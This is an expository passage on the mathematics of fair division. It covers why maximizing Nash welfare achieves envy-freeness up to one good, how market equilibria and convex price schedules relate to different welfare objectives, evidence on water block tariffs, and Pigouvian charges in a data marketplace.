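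An allocation is envy-free if nobody would rather have someone else's bundle. This is impossible when two heirs both want the only painting. The usual substitute is envy-freeness up to one good (EF1), which allows A to envy B if removing one good from B's bundle would end the envy.

Taking turns to pick goods, as in a sports draft, achieves EF1. But the result may not be Pareto optimal, since everyone ends up with nearly the same number of goods, and two people might both gain if one traded a single good for several of the other's. Caragiannis, Kurokawa and colleagues (2019), in *The Unreasonable Fairness of Maximum Nash Welfare*, proved that maximising the product achieves both EF1 and Pareto optimality.

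To prove this, assume that everyone has a positive utility at the maximum. If someone could gain at nobody's expense, the product could rise, so the allocation is Pareto optimal. Now suppose that A would still envy B whichever single good we removed from B's bundle. Let a and b be A's and B's values for their own bundles, and let e be A's value for B's bundle. Among the goods in B's bundle that A wants, pick the one with the lowest ratio t/s, where t is its value to B and s is its value to A.

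1. The lowest ratio can't exceed the ratio for the whole bundle, so t/s ≤ b/e.
2. A still envies B without this good, so a < e − s, or a + s < e.
3. Multiplying the two inequalities gives t(a + s) < sb.
4. If the good moves from B to A, the product of their utilities becomes (a + s)(b − t) = ab + sb − t(a + s), which is more than ab.

So the product was not at its maximum, which contradicts the assumption. If no allocation gives everyone positive utility, Caragiannis and colleagues first find the largest group of people who can all have positive utility at once, and then maximize the product of their utilities.

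Maximising the sum of utilities can violate EF1 even with two people. Suppose A values three goods at 5, 5 and 0, and B values them at 4, 4 and 2. The sum is highest when A gets the first two goods and B gets the third. B then has a utility of 2, but would value A's bundle at 4 even after one good was removed from it.

Leximin fails too, though the example needs three people. This is the one in Caragiannis and colleagues, with every value multiplied by 30.

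| | Good 1 | Good 2 | Good 3 | Good 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's values | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B's values | 20 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| C's values | 0 | 6 | 12 | 12 |

A has zero utility without good 1. If A gets it, the minimum utility is highest when B gets goods 3 and 4 and C gets good 2, for utilities of 30, 10 and 6. No other allocation has a minimum of 6, so leximin also selects this one. But C values B's bundle at 24, and at 12 with one good removed, which is still more than the 6 C gets from its own. Moving good 3 to C changes the utilities to 30, 5 and 18. This raises the product from 1,800 to 2,700, and removing one good from the envied bundle now eliminates any remaining envy, but the minimum falls to 5.

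A planner could also maximize the sum among only the allocations that satisfy EF1. Caragiannis and colleagues used a computer search to find a case with four people and ten goods in which the result is not Pareto optimal. Two people could both gain by swapping goods, but the swap would make a third person envy one of them by more than one good.

These results helped change how the fair-division website Spliddit divides goods. In January 2016 a user who had to share more than 30 pieces of furniture with his brothers reported that the site's demo had split five equally valued goods among three people as 3, 1 and 1. Maximizing the product splits them as 2, 2 and 1, and Spliddit switched to that method in May.

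EF1 is a weak guarantee, though, and leximin sometimes does better. Suppose A values three goods at 4, 1 and 5, and B values them at 1, 4 and 5. The product is highest, at 36, when one person has a utility of 4 and the other has 9, and the person with 4 envies the other. Leximin gives the third good to one person and the first two to the other, so both have 5 and neither feels envy. Whenever two people assign the same total value to all the goods, leximin finds an envy-free allocation if one exists. Each person has at least half of the total in any envy-free allocation, so the allocation with the highest minimum must also give each of them at least half.

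*Envy-freeness up to any item with high Nash welfare* (Caragiannis, Gravin and Huang, 2019) gives an example with three heirs in symmetric positions. The product is highest when Alice gets $9,000 of value, Bob $19,000 and Carol $9,000, which leaves Bob with more than the other two together. Caragiannis, Gravin and Huang prefer an allocation worth $9,000, $10,000 and $15,000, which leximin also ranks higher. This allocation passes a stricter test, in which removing any good from the envied bundle, not just the most valuable one, must eliminate the envy.

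Besides EF1, maximizing the product guarantees everyone a fraction of their maximin share. A person's maximin share is what they could secure by dividing the goods into n bundles, one for each of n people, and taking the worst bundle. Caragiannis and colleagues prove that maximizing the product gives everyone at least 2/(1 + √(4n − 3)) of this share, which is about 62% for two people and 50% for three. EF1 and Pareto optimality alone guarantee only 1/n of it. Results were much better than the guarantee in 1,281 real cases from Spliddit, where everyone got their full maximin share more than 95% of the time and nobody got less than three quarters of it.

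### Could another objective do as well?

Suppose A and B divide 1,000 identical goods, each worth 4 to A and 1 to B.

| Objective | Goods for A | Goods for B | A's utility | B's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare (ρ = 1) | 1,000 | 0 | 4,000 | 0 |
| CES welfare with ρ = 1/2 | 800 | 200 | 3,200 | 200 |
| Nash welfare | 500 | 500 | 2,000 | 500 |
| Egalitarian welfare | 200 | 800 | 800 | 800 |

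Only the product leads to an equal split. With ρ = 1/2, B would envy A until A lost 600 goods, and under the minimum, A would envy B until B lost 600. Envy depends only on how each person compares bundles by their own values, so multiplying A's values by 4 doesn't change it. A planner who trusts the values may still think the equal split ignores important information, since each good is worth four times as much to A.

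A series of theorems shows that the same is true of a much larger set of objectives. *A Characterization of Maximum Nash Welfare for Indivisible Goods* (Suksompong, 2022) proves that among rules that maximize a sum f(u₁) + … + f(uₙ), with the same increasing function f for everyone, only the product, for which f is the logarithm, always achieves EF1. The proof uses people who each value nearly all the goods equally, but on different scales from one another. EF1 requires the rule to share those goods evenly, and the rule does so at every scale only if the increase in f from k goods to k + 1 doesn't depend on what each good is worth. A second identical good always adds log 2 with the logarithm, but with the square root it adds about 0.41 if the goods are worth 1 each and 4.1 if they are worth 100 each, so people whose values are larger get more goods.

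*Extending the Characterization of Maximum Nash Welfare* (Yuen and Suksompong, 2023) extends this result to rules that maximize any function of the utilities that is continuous and strictly increasing when utilities are positive. The theorem doesn't cover the minimum, which is not strictly increasing, or leximin, which no function represents, but the four-good example rules out both.

In *Characterizing Maximum Nash Welfare*, Celine, Suksompong and Teh (2026) showed in October that the product is still the only objective that qualifies under slightly weaker forms of fairness. They replaced EF1 with envy-freeness up to k goods, for any fixed k, or with proportionality up to k goods, under which everyone would reach 1/n of their value for all the goods if they got at most k more. The result holds even if all the goods are identical. With enough goods, k of them make almost no difference to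 anyone's share, so a qualifying rule has to split identical goods almost equally, however each person's utility is scaled. The proof shows that multiplying one person's utility by any number and dividing another's by the same number must then leave welfare unchanged, which makes welfare a function of the product.

Scaling everyone's values so that they add up to the same total doesn't help much, as *On the Fairness of Additive Welfarist Rules* (Celine, Suksompong and Yuen, 2024) shows. If the goods are also identical, every strictly concave f (one whose slope keeps falling) achieves EF1. If the goods differ and there are at least three people, only the logarithm achieves it.

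When every good's value is a whole number, maximising harmonic welfare also guarantees EF1. Harmonic welfare gives a person with utility u a score of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/u and adds up the scores. The score resembles the logarithm of u, but a utility of zero scores 0 instead of minus infinity. The theorems above don't apply here because their proofs rely on goods with arbitrarily small or finely adjusted values, which whole numbers don't allow. This exception matters in practice because Spliddit's users divide 1,000 points in whole numbers.

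Celine, Suksompong and Yuen give a ten-person example that shows an advantage of harmonic welfare over the product. The only way to give everyone something leaves one person with 10 and the other nine with 1 each, for a total of 19, and this allocation maximises the product. Another allocation leaves one person with 0, seven with 9 each and two with 10 each, for a total of 83. It also satisfies EF1 and Pareto optimality, and harmonic welfare ranks it higher. Only one person is worse off than under the first allocation, by a single point. However, harmonic welfare depends on the unit. When a person's value u is large, their score is close to log u + 0.58, so recording the same values in finer units raises the penalty for leaving someone with nothing. If each point were split into a billion smaller ones, harmonic welfare would favour the same allocation as the product.

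All these theorems concern rules that maximize some function of the utilities. Other procedures can satisfy the same conditions, and Suksompong mentions one from 2018 that achieves both EF1 and Pareto optimality and runs faster.

The results also depend on additive utilities. Suppose A and B can each use only two of four goods. A values them at 1, 1, 0 and 0, and B at 2.5, 2.5, 1 and 1. The product is highest when A gets the first two, but B then has 2 and would envy A even if one of A's goods were removed, because the other is worth 2.5 to B. Chaudhury, Cheung and colleagues (2018), in *On Fair Division for Indivisible Items*, show that EF1 can also fail if there are several copies of a good and each further copy is worth less to the same person. Exclusive data licences may well have this problem, because datasets often overlap, so a second adds less than the first. If utilities are additive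 and each good is worth either 1 or 0 to each person, the product, leximin and every objective with a strictly concave f lead to the same allocations. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, in *Fair Division with Binary Valuations*, prove that no group can gain by misreporting its values in this case if ties are broken in a suitable way.

### How hard are the objectives to maximize?

With additive utilities, the sum is easy to maximize by giving each good to whoever values it most. Maximizing the product or the minimum is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case in time polynomial in its size. Researchers therefore look for fast methods that always get within some factor of the best value, such as a factor of 2, which guarantees at least half of it.

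For the product, researchers measure this factor on the geometric mean, the nth root of the product. The first method with a constant factor achieved 2.889, later work brought this down to 2, and a 2018 method reached about 1.445. Chaudhury and colleagues obtained the same 1.445 when goods come in several copies and each person's utility has a cap. The guarantee for the product itself is weaker. With ten people, a geometric mean too low by a factor of 1.445 means a product too low by a factor of about 40.

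Getting arbitrarily close to the best geometric mean is also NP-hard. *Maximizing Nash Social Welfare in 2-Value Instances* proves that this remains true when each good can take only two values, though it rules out only approximation within a factor of 1.000015.

An allocation with a nearly maximal product can also lack the fairness that makes maximising the product attractive. *Improving Nash Social Welfare Approximations* reports that earlier approximation methods don't preserve all of the guarantees that hold at the exact maximum, and presents a factor-2 approximation method to address this. Small cases don't require approximation. Spliddit's exact method divides 150 goods among 50 people in less than 30 seconds.

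Computer scientists call maximizing the minimum the Santa Claus problem, after a Santa who wants the least happy child to be as happy as possible. *Integrality Gap of 3.4 for Santa Claus* (Boehmer and Huang, 2026) reports that when any child may value any present at any amount, the best known method guarantees the least happy of n children 1/n^ε of the best possible result. Here ε can be any positive number, but smaller values take longer to compute. With 1,000 children and ε = 1/3, the least happy child might get only a tenth of what is possible. Yet nobody has proved that a fast method can't guarantee just under half.

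Much better methods exist if each present has a fixed value and each child either wants it or doesn't. A fast method can then find an allocation whose minimum is within a factor of 4 of the best possible. Boehmer and Huang prove that a fast calculation can estimate the best possible minimum to within a factor of 3.4, but their proof doesn't provide a fast way to find an allocation within that factor.

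The problem is also easier when every good is small. *Cycle Cancellation for Submodular Fractional Allocations and Applications* (2025) covers overlapping goods, which add less value the more a person already has. If no single good is worth more than a tiny fraction of the best possible minimum, its method guarantees the worst-off person about 63% of that minimum. This guarantee could apply to a platform that hands out thousands of small advertising slots, but not to one that auctions a few exclusive licences.

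## Which objective do market prices serve, and can other price schedules serve another?

A planner who calculates the best allocation directly has to know how much each participant values each good. In a market nobody has to collect this information, because buyers compare the prices with their own values. The outcome can still maximize one of the objectives. A constant price per unit leads to the highest total value if buyers can spend their money elsewhere, and to the highest Nash welfare, with larger budgets counting for more, if they have fixed budgets and no use for leftover money. A planner with a different objective can try a schedule in which the price per unit depends on the quantity bought.

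The results below are about competitive equilibrium, a set of prices at which the bundles buyers choose add up to the supply of every good with a positive price. Buyers take the prices as given. Unless stated otherwise, the goods are divisible, like water or computing time. Nobody's purchase harms anyone else.

### Buyers who can spend their money elsewhere

Suppose there is one unit of water, and buyers A, B and C value it at 1, 2 and 6 per unit. Each has quasi-linear utility, which is the value of the water they get minus what they pay. The only unit price that balances supply and demand is 6. At a lower price C would want more water than there is, and at a higher price nobody would buy any. At 6, C is just willing to take the whole unit, and A and B buy nothing. The total value is 6, the highest possible.

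For quasi-linear buyers, the First Welfare Theorem states that a competitive equilibrium with constant unit prices maximizes the sum of valuations. The proof compares the equilibrium with any other allocation of the goods. At the equilibrium prices, each buyer's value minus payment is at least as high for their own bundle as for the bundle they would get in the other allocation. Summed over all buyers, total value minus total payments is therefore at least as high at the equilibrium. Total payments are also at least as high there, because every good with a positive price sells out, so total value can't be lower. Goel and Plaut note that the argument needs no assumption about the valuations and also works for indivisible goods, although an equilibrium may not exist in that case.

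The theorem is about value before payment. C pays 6 for water worth 6, so all three buyers end with a utility of 0 and the seller gets all the value. Total welfare is at its maximum only if it includes the seller's revenue.

The Second Welfare Theorem states that a suitable redistribution of money can turn any Pareto optimal allocation into an equilibrium. This doesn't help a planner who wants to spread the water more evenly here. Giving A cash doesn't change what A buys, since A would still rather keep the cash than pay 6 for something worth 1. And when buyers value money as well as water, an allocation with less than the highest total value is not Pareto optimal. If A had a third of the water, C could offer to buy it for 1. A would give up a value of 1/3 and C would gain a value of 2, so both would gain from the trade. Any schedule that spreads the good among quasi-linear buyers therefore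 has to stop them from reselling it.

### Buyers with fixed budgets

In a Fisher market, which Irving Fisher proposed in 1891, each buyer has a fixed budget and no use for leftover money. A department whose budget expires at the end of the year is nearly in this position, as are students with points they can spend only on courses. Kroer, Peysakhovich and colleagues (2019) mention in *Computing large market equilibria using abstractions* that the Wharton business school allocates courses with a method of this kind.

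If A, B and C each have a budget of 1, they all spend it on water, the price is 3, and each gets a third. C's higher value makes no difference because C has no more money than A or B. The equal split also maximizes the product of utilities.

With more than one good, values do matter. Suppose A values a unit of computing time at 3 and a unit of storage at 1, B values them at 4 and 2, and there is one unit of each. Total value is highest when B gets everything. If each has a budget of 1, the equilibrium prices are 4/3 for computing time and 2/3 for storage. A buys three quarters of the computing time, and B buys the other quarter and all the storage. Their utilities are 2.25 and 3, and the product of these, 6.75, is the highest possible. An even split of both goods would give a product of 2 × 3 = 6.

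Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale found the general result in 1959. They considered the problem of maximizing B₁ log u₁ + … + Bₙ log uₙ, where Bᵢ is buyer i's budget and uᵢ is buyer i's utility, without handing out more of any good than there is. This is the logarithm of Nash welfare with each utility raised to the power of the buyer's budget. Each good j has a multiplier qⱼ, which is the rate at which the objective would rise with extra supply of that good. Using the multipliers as prices gives an equilibrium:

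1. At the maximum, a little more of good j for buyer i raises the objective at the rate Bᵢ/uᵢ times buyer i's marginal utility from the good. This rate equals qⱼ if buyer i gets some of good j, and is at most qⱼ otherwise.
2. So for every good that buyer i gets, marginal utility divided by price is uᵢ/Bᵢ, and no other good offers more. Kroer and colleagues call this equal "bang per buck". No buyer can gain by moving money from one good to another.
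3. Multiply both sides of the equality in step 1 by the quantity that buyer i gets and add up over the goods. The right side is now buyer i's total bill. The left side is Bᵢ/uᵢ times the sum of quantities times marginal utilities. If doubling a bundle always doubles its utility, this sum is exactly uᵢ, by a theorem of Euler's. So the bill is Bᵢ, and each buyer spends exactly their budget.
4. A multiplier is positive only if the good runs out, so every good with a positive price sells out.

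The steps also work in reverse, so every equilibrium of such a market maximizes budget-weighted Nash welfare. In the example, A gets a utility of 2.25 per dollar spent on computing time and 1.5 per dollar spent on storage, so A buys only computing time. B gets 3 per dollar on either good, so B is willing to buy both.

The objective has to be the product because the market can't respond to the scale of anyone's values. If C's value for water rises from 6 to 60, for example, C still spends a budget of 1. Nash welfare is the only objective in the CES family whose optimal allocation doesn't depend on that scale either. When buyers can use their money elsewhere, the amount they spend does depend on the scale, and the market can maximize a sum.

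The same prices can fit both descriptions. Goel and Plaut show that an equilibrium with quasi-linear buyers is also an equilibrium of a Fisher market in which each buyer's budget is the amount they chose to spend. In the first water market those budgets are 0, 0 and 6, so the budget-weighted product of utilities depends only on C's utility and is highest when C gets all the water.

Markets weight Nash welfare by buyers' budgets, so they don't generally maximize its usual, equally weighted form. If A, B and C have budgets of 1, 2 and 3, they get 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2 of the water. With equal budgets, the equilibrium is envy-free, because each buyer could have afforded anyone else's bundle and chose their own. Hal Varian proposed this way of dividing goods fairly in 1974 and called it competitive equilibrium from equal incomes. A planner can set it up by giving everyone the same number of tokens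 that are worthless outside the market.

Equivalently, at equilibrium no change to the allocation can make the budget-weighted sum of percentage gains positive. Network engineers call this proportional fairness. *Balancing Costs and Utilities in Future Networks via Market Equilibrium with Externalities* (2025) derives it for a market in network resources, which shows that the link to Nash welfare can hold even with externalities.

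### When doubling the bundle doesn't double the utility

Step 3 assumes that doubling a bundle doubles its utility. If utility levels off instead, the market allocation may not maximize the product of utilities. Suppose two people with equal budgets buy a single good, and they have the same utilities as the rich person and the cautious poor one who divided $100 earlier. The market gives each person half the good because they spend the same amount, but the product is highest when the person with the square-root utility gets a third.

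*Approximating Competitive Equilibrium by Nash Welfare* (Garg, Tao and Végh, 2024) shows that when utilities are concave, every equilibrium achieves at least 69% of the highest possible Nash welfare, measured as a weighted geometric mean. Concave means that extra goods never add more utility than earlier ones did. No higher guarantee is possible for concave utilities in general, but in the square-root example the equilibrium achieves 96%.

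Conversely, the allocation with the highest Nash welfare is roughly an equilibrium at the prices from Eisenberg and Gale's problem, in that each buyer gets at least half the utility of the best bundle they could afford. If buyer i has budget Bᵢ and gets utility uᵢ at the optimum, spending an extra dollar would add at most uᵢ/Bᵢ, and further dollars never add more than that. Spending a whole extra budget would therefore add at most uᵢ, so no affordable bundle is worth more than 2uᵢ. With equal budgets, each buyer can afford anyone else's bundle, so they value their own at least half as much. The person with the square-root utility, for example, values their own third 71% as much as the other person's two thirds.

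For many kinds of utility, including any that add up across goods, Garg and colleagues prove that maximizing Nash welfare gives every buyer at least half of what they would get in their favorite equilibrium. Such markets can have several equilibria, and one buyer's utility can differ between them by a factor that grows with the number of buyers. Finding even one equilibrium appears to be intractable in general, while methods for maximizing Nash welfare with divisible goods are fast. A planner who can ask buyers for their valuations may therefore do better to calculate the Nash allocation than to wait for a market to reach equilibrium.

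### Prices that rise with quantity

Most buyers of water or data have other uses for their money, so constant unit prices serve total value. Goel and Plaut ask whether another schedule could serve a different member of the CES family. They require the schedule to be anonymous, meaning that buyers of the same bundle pay the same amount. This rules out charging each buyer a different unit price, which would be more flexible but would treat people differently for the same purchase.

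Their rule charges a buyer who takes quantities x₁, x₂, … of the goods

p(x) = ρ(q₁x₁ + q₂x₂ + …)^(1/ρ)

where ρ is the inequality-aversion parameter and the q's are constants that make supply equal demand. At ρ = 1 this is an ordinary constant price for each good. At ρ = 1/2, doubling a purchase quadruples the bill. For any ρ below 1, the first drop costs almost nothing, so everyone buys something.

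The theorem covers valuations that are differentiable, concave and homogeneous of the same degree r for all buyers, which means that doubling a bundle multiplies its value by 2^r. For every ρ above 0 and up to 1, an allocation maximizes CES welfare if and only if some choice of the q's makes it an equilibrium under this rule. (When r is below 1, the rule has an extra constant in front.)

The proof compares what the planner wants with what each buyer wants. Take r = 1, and let v be the value of a buyer's bundle.

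1. At the planner's optimum, as noted earlier, welfare weight times marginal value is the same for every buyer who gets some of a good. Call this common level q. The weight is v^(ρ−1), so the marginal value is q × v^(1−ρ).
2. The buyer keeps buying until the marginal value equals the marginal price. The two conditions agree if the marginal price is q × v^(1−ρ), which is higher for buyers who get more value.
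3. The seller can't see v, only the purchases. But by Euler's theorem, a bundle's quantities times their marginal values add up to v. Combining this with step 1 gives v^ρ = q₁x₁ + q₂x₂ + …, so the purchases reveal the value.
4. Substituting this for v gives a marginal price that depends only on the purchases, and it is exactly the slope of the rule above.

One consequence is that every buyer pays the same fraction ρ of the value they receive.

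With the three water buyers and ρ = 1/2, q is 3 and x units cost 4.5x², so the marginal price is 9x. Each buyer keeps buying until the marginal price reaches their value per unit. A values a unit at 1 and buys 1/9 of a unit, B values it at 2 and buys 2/9, and C values it at 6 and buys 6/9. These amounts add up to the one unit available. For other values of ρ below 1, the optimal shares are proportional to each buyer's value per unit raised to the power ρ/(1 − ρ).

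| Objective | A's share | B's share | C's share | Total value | Schedule that achieves it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum (ρ = 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 6x |
| ρ = 1/2 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 4.56 | 4.5x² |
| Product (ρ → 0) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 3 | Only one with a cap |
| ρ = −1 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 2.30 | None |
| Minimum (ρ → −∞) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.80 | None |

Constant prices are a poor substitute for the rising schedule. If one of 100 buyers values the good very slightly more than the others, that buyer gets everything under a constant price. At ρ = 1/2, CES welfare is then about 1% of what it would be under an equal split.

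Some economists have criticized rising water prices as inefficient. Goel and Plaut reply that such prices aren't necessarily inefficient, because they maximize a different welfare function. This is right for that objective, but the fall in total value from 6 to 4.56 is still a loss to a planner who cares about the sum.

### Where the rule stops working

No anonymous schedule can support any ρ below 0. Maximizing the minimum value, for example, would require A to get 0.6 units and C only 0.1. A would choose 0.6 over 0.1 only if the extra 0.5 units cost at most 0.5, their value to A. But they are worth 3 to C, so C would buy them too. More generally, an anonymous schedule can't get the buyer who values every unit most to take less than the others. Egalitarian welfare requires this because C needs less water than A to reach the same value.

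Nash welfare is a borderline case because smooth price schedules can approach its optimum but not reach it. All three buyers should get a third of a unit, but under a smooth schedule each buyer stops where the marginal price equals their own value, so the marginal price at that quantity would have to be 1, 2 and 6 at once. At ρ = 0.1, a smooth schedule comes close, with shares of 0.30, 0.33 and 0.37. A schedule with a sharp corner can give the exact split if the seller offers everyone up to a third of a unit for free and charges at least 6 per unit beyond that. With several goods, the free limit applies to the total q₁x₁ + q₂x₂ + …, so buyers can choose their own mix. This is equivalent to giving each buyer a token budget and running a Fisher market.

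The result also depends on all valuations having the same degree. If one buyer's value is x and another's is √(2x), Goel and Plaut prove that no anonymous schedule maximizes CES welfare for any ρ between 0 and 1. Real buyers probably differ in how fast their needs level off, so the exact result is best read as a guide to the direction of rising prices' effect on welfare.

Buyers can also create fake identities. Under the price 4.5x², C pays 2 for two thirds of a unit, but only 1 if C splits the purchase evenly between two accounts. C would do even better by buying another two thirds through the second account, which adds 4 in value for a price of 2. If a new account costs less than 2, C wants an unlimited number of them and the market has no equilibrium at this schedule. In general, with r = 1, the rule is safe if (1 − ρ) times each buyer's value is no more than the cost of a new account.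 Goel and Plaut suggest that a planner who favors equality could choose the lowest ρ that meets this condition.

A more complex schedule doesn't solve the problem of buyers opening extra accounts. Suppose C values the good at 6 per unit and everyone else values it at 1. Another buyer who takes x units pays at most x for them, so C could open a second account and buy the same bundle for a gain of at least 6x − x = 5x. To prevent this, 5x must not exceed the cost of an account. If an account costs 0.5, nobody but C can have more than 0.1 units. As the cost of an account falls to zero, C's share approaches the whole supply, which is the allocation that maximizes total welfare. A water utility has some protection because each connection needs a pipe. An online data platform would have to verify who its customers are and stop them from passing the data on.

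The theorem concerns the value of what people receive, not their utility after payment. Replacing a constant price of 6 with the schedule 4.5x² raises the utilities of A, B and C after payment from 0 each to 0.06, 0.22 and 2, and reduces the seller's revenue from 6 to 2.28. If the seller is a public utility that can return its revenue to the buyers in equal lump sums, A and B are better off at the constant price, which leaves each buyer with a utility of 2. The schedule leaves A, B and C with 0.82, 0.98 and 2.76.

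| Schedule, with revenue returned equally | A's utility | B's utility | C's utility | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6x | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| 4.5x² | 0.81 | 0.98 | 2.76 | 4.56 | 2.21 | 0.81 |

The constant price with a rebate is better by all three objectives. The example is extreme, because the price takes all of C's gain, but the advantage in the sum is general. The case for the rising schedule therefore depends on the planner either being unable to hand out the revenue or caring about who gets the water itself. (A rebate for each account would attract fake identities too.)

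The planner also has to find the q's. Goel and Plaut describe a procedure that repeatedly asks buyers for their marginal values. For a single good, they also give a different payment rule that makes honest reporting optimal. They don't claim the procedure is practical yet.

### Price curves for buyers with fixed budgets

Rising and falling price schedules can do more when money has no outside use. Goel and colleagues study Fisher markets with Leontief utilities, where buyers need goods in fixed proportions, such as one processor for every two units of memory. In their main case, bandwidth, each user sends data along a fixed route and needs the same amount of capacity on every link. All users have a budget of 1.

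They prove that, for every ρ below 1 other than 0, charging qⱼx^(1−ρ) for x units on link j can support an allocation that maximizes CES welfare. At ρ = 0 the formula becomes a constant unit price, which Eisenberg and Gale's result already covers. Price curves can therefore support optimal allocations for almost the whole CES family, including the negative values of ρ for which no anonymous schedule can do so when buyers are quasi-linear.

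Their smallest example has two links, each with a capacity of 1. User 1 needs the first link, user 2 needs the second, and user 3 needs both.

| ρ | Price of x units on each link | Users 1 and 2 | User 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1.12√x | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.80 |
| 0 | 1.5x | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1.67 |
| −1 | 2.91x² | 0.59 | 0.41 | 1.59 |
| −10 | about 1,460x¹¹ | 0.52 | 0.48 | 1.52 |

Bulk discounts favor users 1 and 2, who buy a lot on one link, while unit prices that rise with quantity favor user 3, who spreads the same budget over two links. A price proportional to x² serves the objective with ρ = −1 here but ρ = 1/2 with the water buyers, so we can't infer a schedule's objective from its shape unless we also know what the buyers' money is worth to them.

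Price curves still cannot maximize either end of the family, the sum or the minimum. The sum is highest when users 1 and 2 get everything, but user 3 has a budget and can always buy something. The minimum is highest when everyone gets 0.5, but user 3 would then be buying as much of each good as users 1 and 2 combined, so if they each paid 1, user 3 would have to pay 2. Steep enough curves can still bring the minimum as close to its maximum as the planner likes.

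These results hold because every user needs exactly one unit of capacity per unit of data, so the amount a user buys directly measures how well off they are. If two users share a single link and one needs twice as much capacity as the other for the same utility, equal budgets give them half the link each under any price curve. That split maximizes the product of their utilities, but not the total or the minimum. Unequal budgets also change the objective, since the curves then maximize a version of CES welfare in which each user's budget is a weight.

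### Who gains from rising water prices?

Rising price schedules are most common for water. Under an increasing block tariff, a household pays a low price per cubic meter up to some limit and higher prices for the blocks above it. Goel and Plaut list studies of such tariffs in Israel, South Africa, Spain, Jordan and the United States. *Water and Sanitation Service Delivery, Pricing, and the Poor* (Fuente, Gatua and colleagues, 2015) reports that these tariffs are among the most widely used, partly because people believe they can direct subsidies to low-income households. *A Diagnostic Tool for Estimating the Incidence of Subsidies* (2014) describes the reasoning behind this belief, which is that poor households supposedly use less water than rich ones, so a cheap first block should mostly help the poor.

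The convex pricing theorem doesn't establish this. It shows that rising prices spread water more evenly between buyers who value it differently, whether or not the buyers who value it less are poor. It also covers only those who can buy at the posted prices.

Water subsidies often fail to reach the poor. The World Bank's *Water and Sanitation Subsidies Need to Better Benefit the Poor* (2019) reports that the richest fifth of the population receives 56% of water and sanitation subsidies, and the poorest fifth 6%, in the ten low- and middle-income countries studied, which include Nigeria, Bangladesh and Panama. These figures cover all water and sanitation subsidies, so they don't show how block tariffs compare with constant prices. The World Bank explains that subsidies tend to go to piped networks, while many poorer households have no connection at home. *Study of the Distributional Performance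 of Piped Water Consumption Subsidies* (Abramovsky, Andres and colleagues, 2020) found that the richest households captured most of the money spent on piped water subsidies in all ten countries. According to Stanford WHD, a research program on water, health and development, almost none of the lowest-income households in Niger, Mali, Uganda and Ethiopia received a water subsidy.

A block tariff can be regressive even among connected households if most of its prices are below cost. Suppose water costs $3 per cubic meter to supply, and a utility charges $1 for each of the first 10 cubic meters a month and $2 for each one after that. A household that uses 10 cubic meters pays $10 for water that costs $30 to supply, a subsidy of $20. A household that uses 30 pays $50 for water that costs $90, so it gets twice the subsidy, $40, even though it pays a higher average price.

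If prices in the upper blocks are above cost, large users subsidize small ones, but this helps the poor only to the extent that small users are poor. The Global Water Partnership's *Beyond increasing block tariffs* predicts that most utilities with these tariffs would find only a weak positive correlation between water use and income if they surveyed their customers. The Water Institute at UNC (2016) likewise concludes that block tariffs do poorly at getting subsidies to low-income households.

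Shared connections weaken the link further. According to a factsheet by SSWM (2019), an online resource on water management, block tariffs penalize large poor families and households that share a connection. Under a price proportional to x², two households that use equal amounts of water pay twice as much on one meter as they would on separate meters, because they are charged as a single large buyer. This is the reverse of the fake identity problem, in which a rich buyer with several accounts is charged as several small buyers.

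If the utility must cover its costs, someone has to pay for the cheap first block. *Increasing Block Tariffs in the Water Sector* models a utility that must break even while every household gets a subsistence amount of water. It finds that a progressive tariff hurts the "almost poor", and a calculation with data from Bangladesh supports this.

The Global Water Partnership paper recommends water prices that reflect the full cost of supply and a separate program to help poor households. This resembles the constant price with a rebate that John Boland and Dale Whittington recommended for water in 2000. However, a rebate on the water bill would not reach people without a connection. To raise the utility of the worst-off, a water supplier might have to spend the money on new pipes or public taps instead.

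## How can a transaction charge raise total welfare?

The case for a constant price per unit assumed that nobody's purchase harms anyone else. When purchases do harm others, buyers who consider only the price and their own value buy too much, and total welfare is below its maximum. The standard remedy is to charge buyers for the harm they cause.

### Pigou's idea

Pigou, in *The Economics of Welfare*, distinguished the private net product of an investment, what the investor gets, from the social net product, which also counts what everyone else gains or loses. A factory in a residential district spoils the neighborhood, cars wear out the roads, and alcohol sales lead to spending on police and prisons. Because these losses fall on third parties, a better contract between buyer and seller can't fix them, but the state can tax the activity, or subsidize it if the side effects are good. One of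 Pigou's examples was the British petrol duty, which paid for roads.

Suppose each ton that a factory makes harms its neighbors by 4, and its profit per extra ton falls steadily from 10 on the first ton to 0 on the tenth. Without a charge, it makes 10 tons. The last four each bring in less than 4, so they lower total welfare by a total of 8. A charge of 4 per ton makes the factory stop at 6 tons and removes the whole loss, if total welfare includes whoever collects the charge. A charge of 2 makes it stop at 8 tons and leaves a loss of 2. Half the full charge removes three quarters of the loss because the factory gives up its least profitable tons first. In general, if the factory pays for a share α of the harm, the remaining loss is (1 − α)² of the original.

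Economists call such charges Pigouvian taxes. Aslanbeigui and Oakes argue in *On Pigou's Theory of Economic Policy Analysis* that Pigou analyzed what these taxes would do rather than simply advocating them. His judgments on any given policy depended on conditions such as whether the government had the data and competent staff to carry it out. A platform that wants to charge for harm has the same problem, since it first has to estimate the harm.

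### A market for data

Hossain and Chen apply the idea to a marketplace with n buyers and k sellers. Each seller offers one dataset at a posted price and can't refuse to sell. Any number of buyers can have the same dataset. The buyers all choose at the same time. Each can order any combination of datasets, including none, so each buyer has 2ᵏ possible orders.

Buyer i's utility is

uᵢ = gᵢ − hᵢ − Tᵢ

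Here gᵢ is the net gain from buyer i's order (its value minus the sellers' prices), hᵢ is the harm buyer i suffers from all the other buyers' orders, and Tᵢ is the platform's charge. An order's value, its price and the total harm it causes each lie between 0 and 1. Datasets may overlap in any way, so two together can be worth much less than the sum of their separate values. Buyers who order nothing still suffer harm. In the basic model, buyers know their values from the start, but Hossain and Chen also study buyers who learn them by trading repeatedly.

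Total welfare here is the sum of the buyers' utilities alone, so the prices they pay count as a loss.

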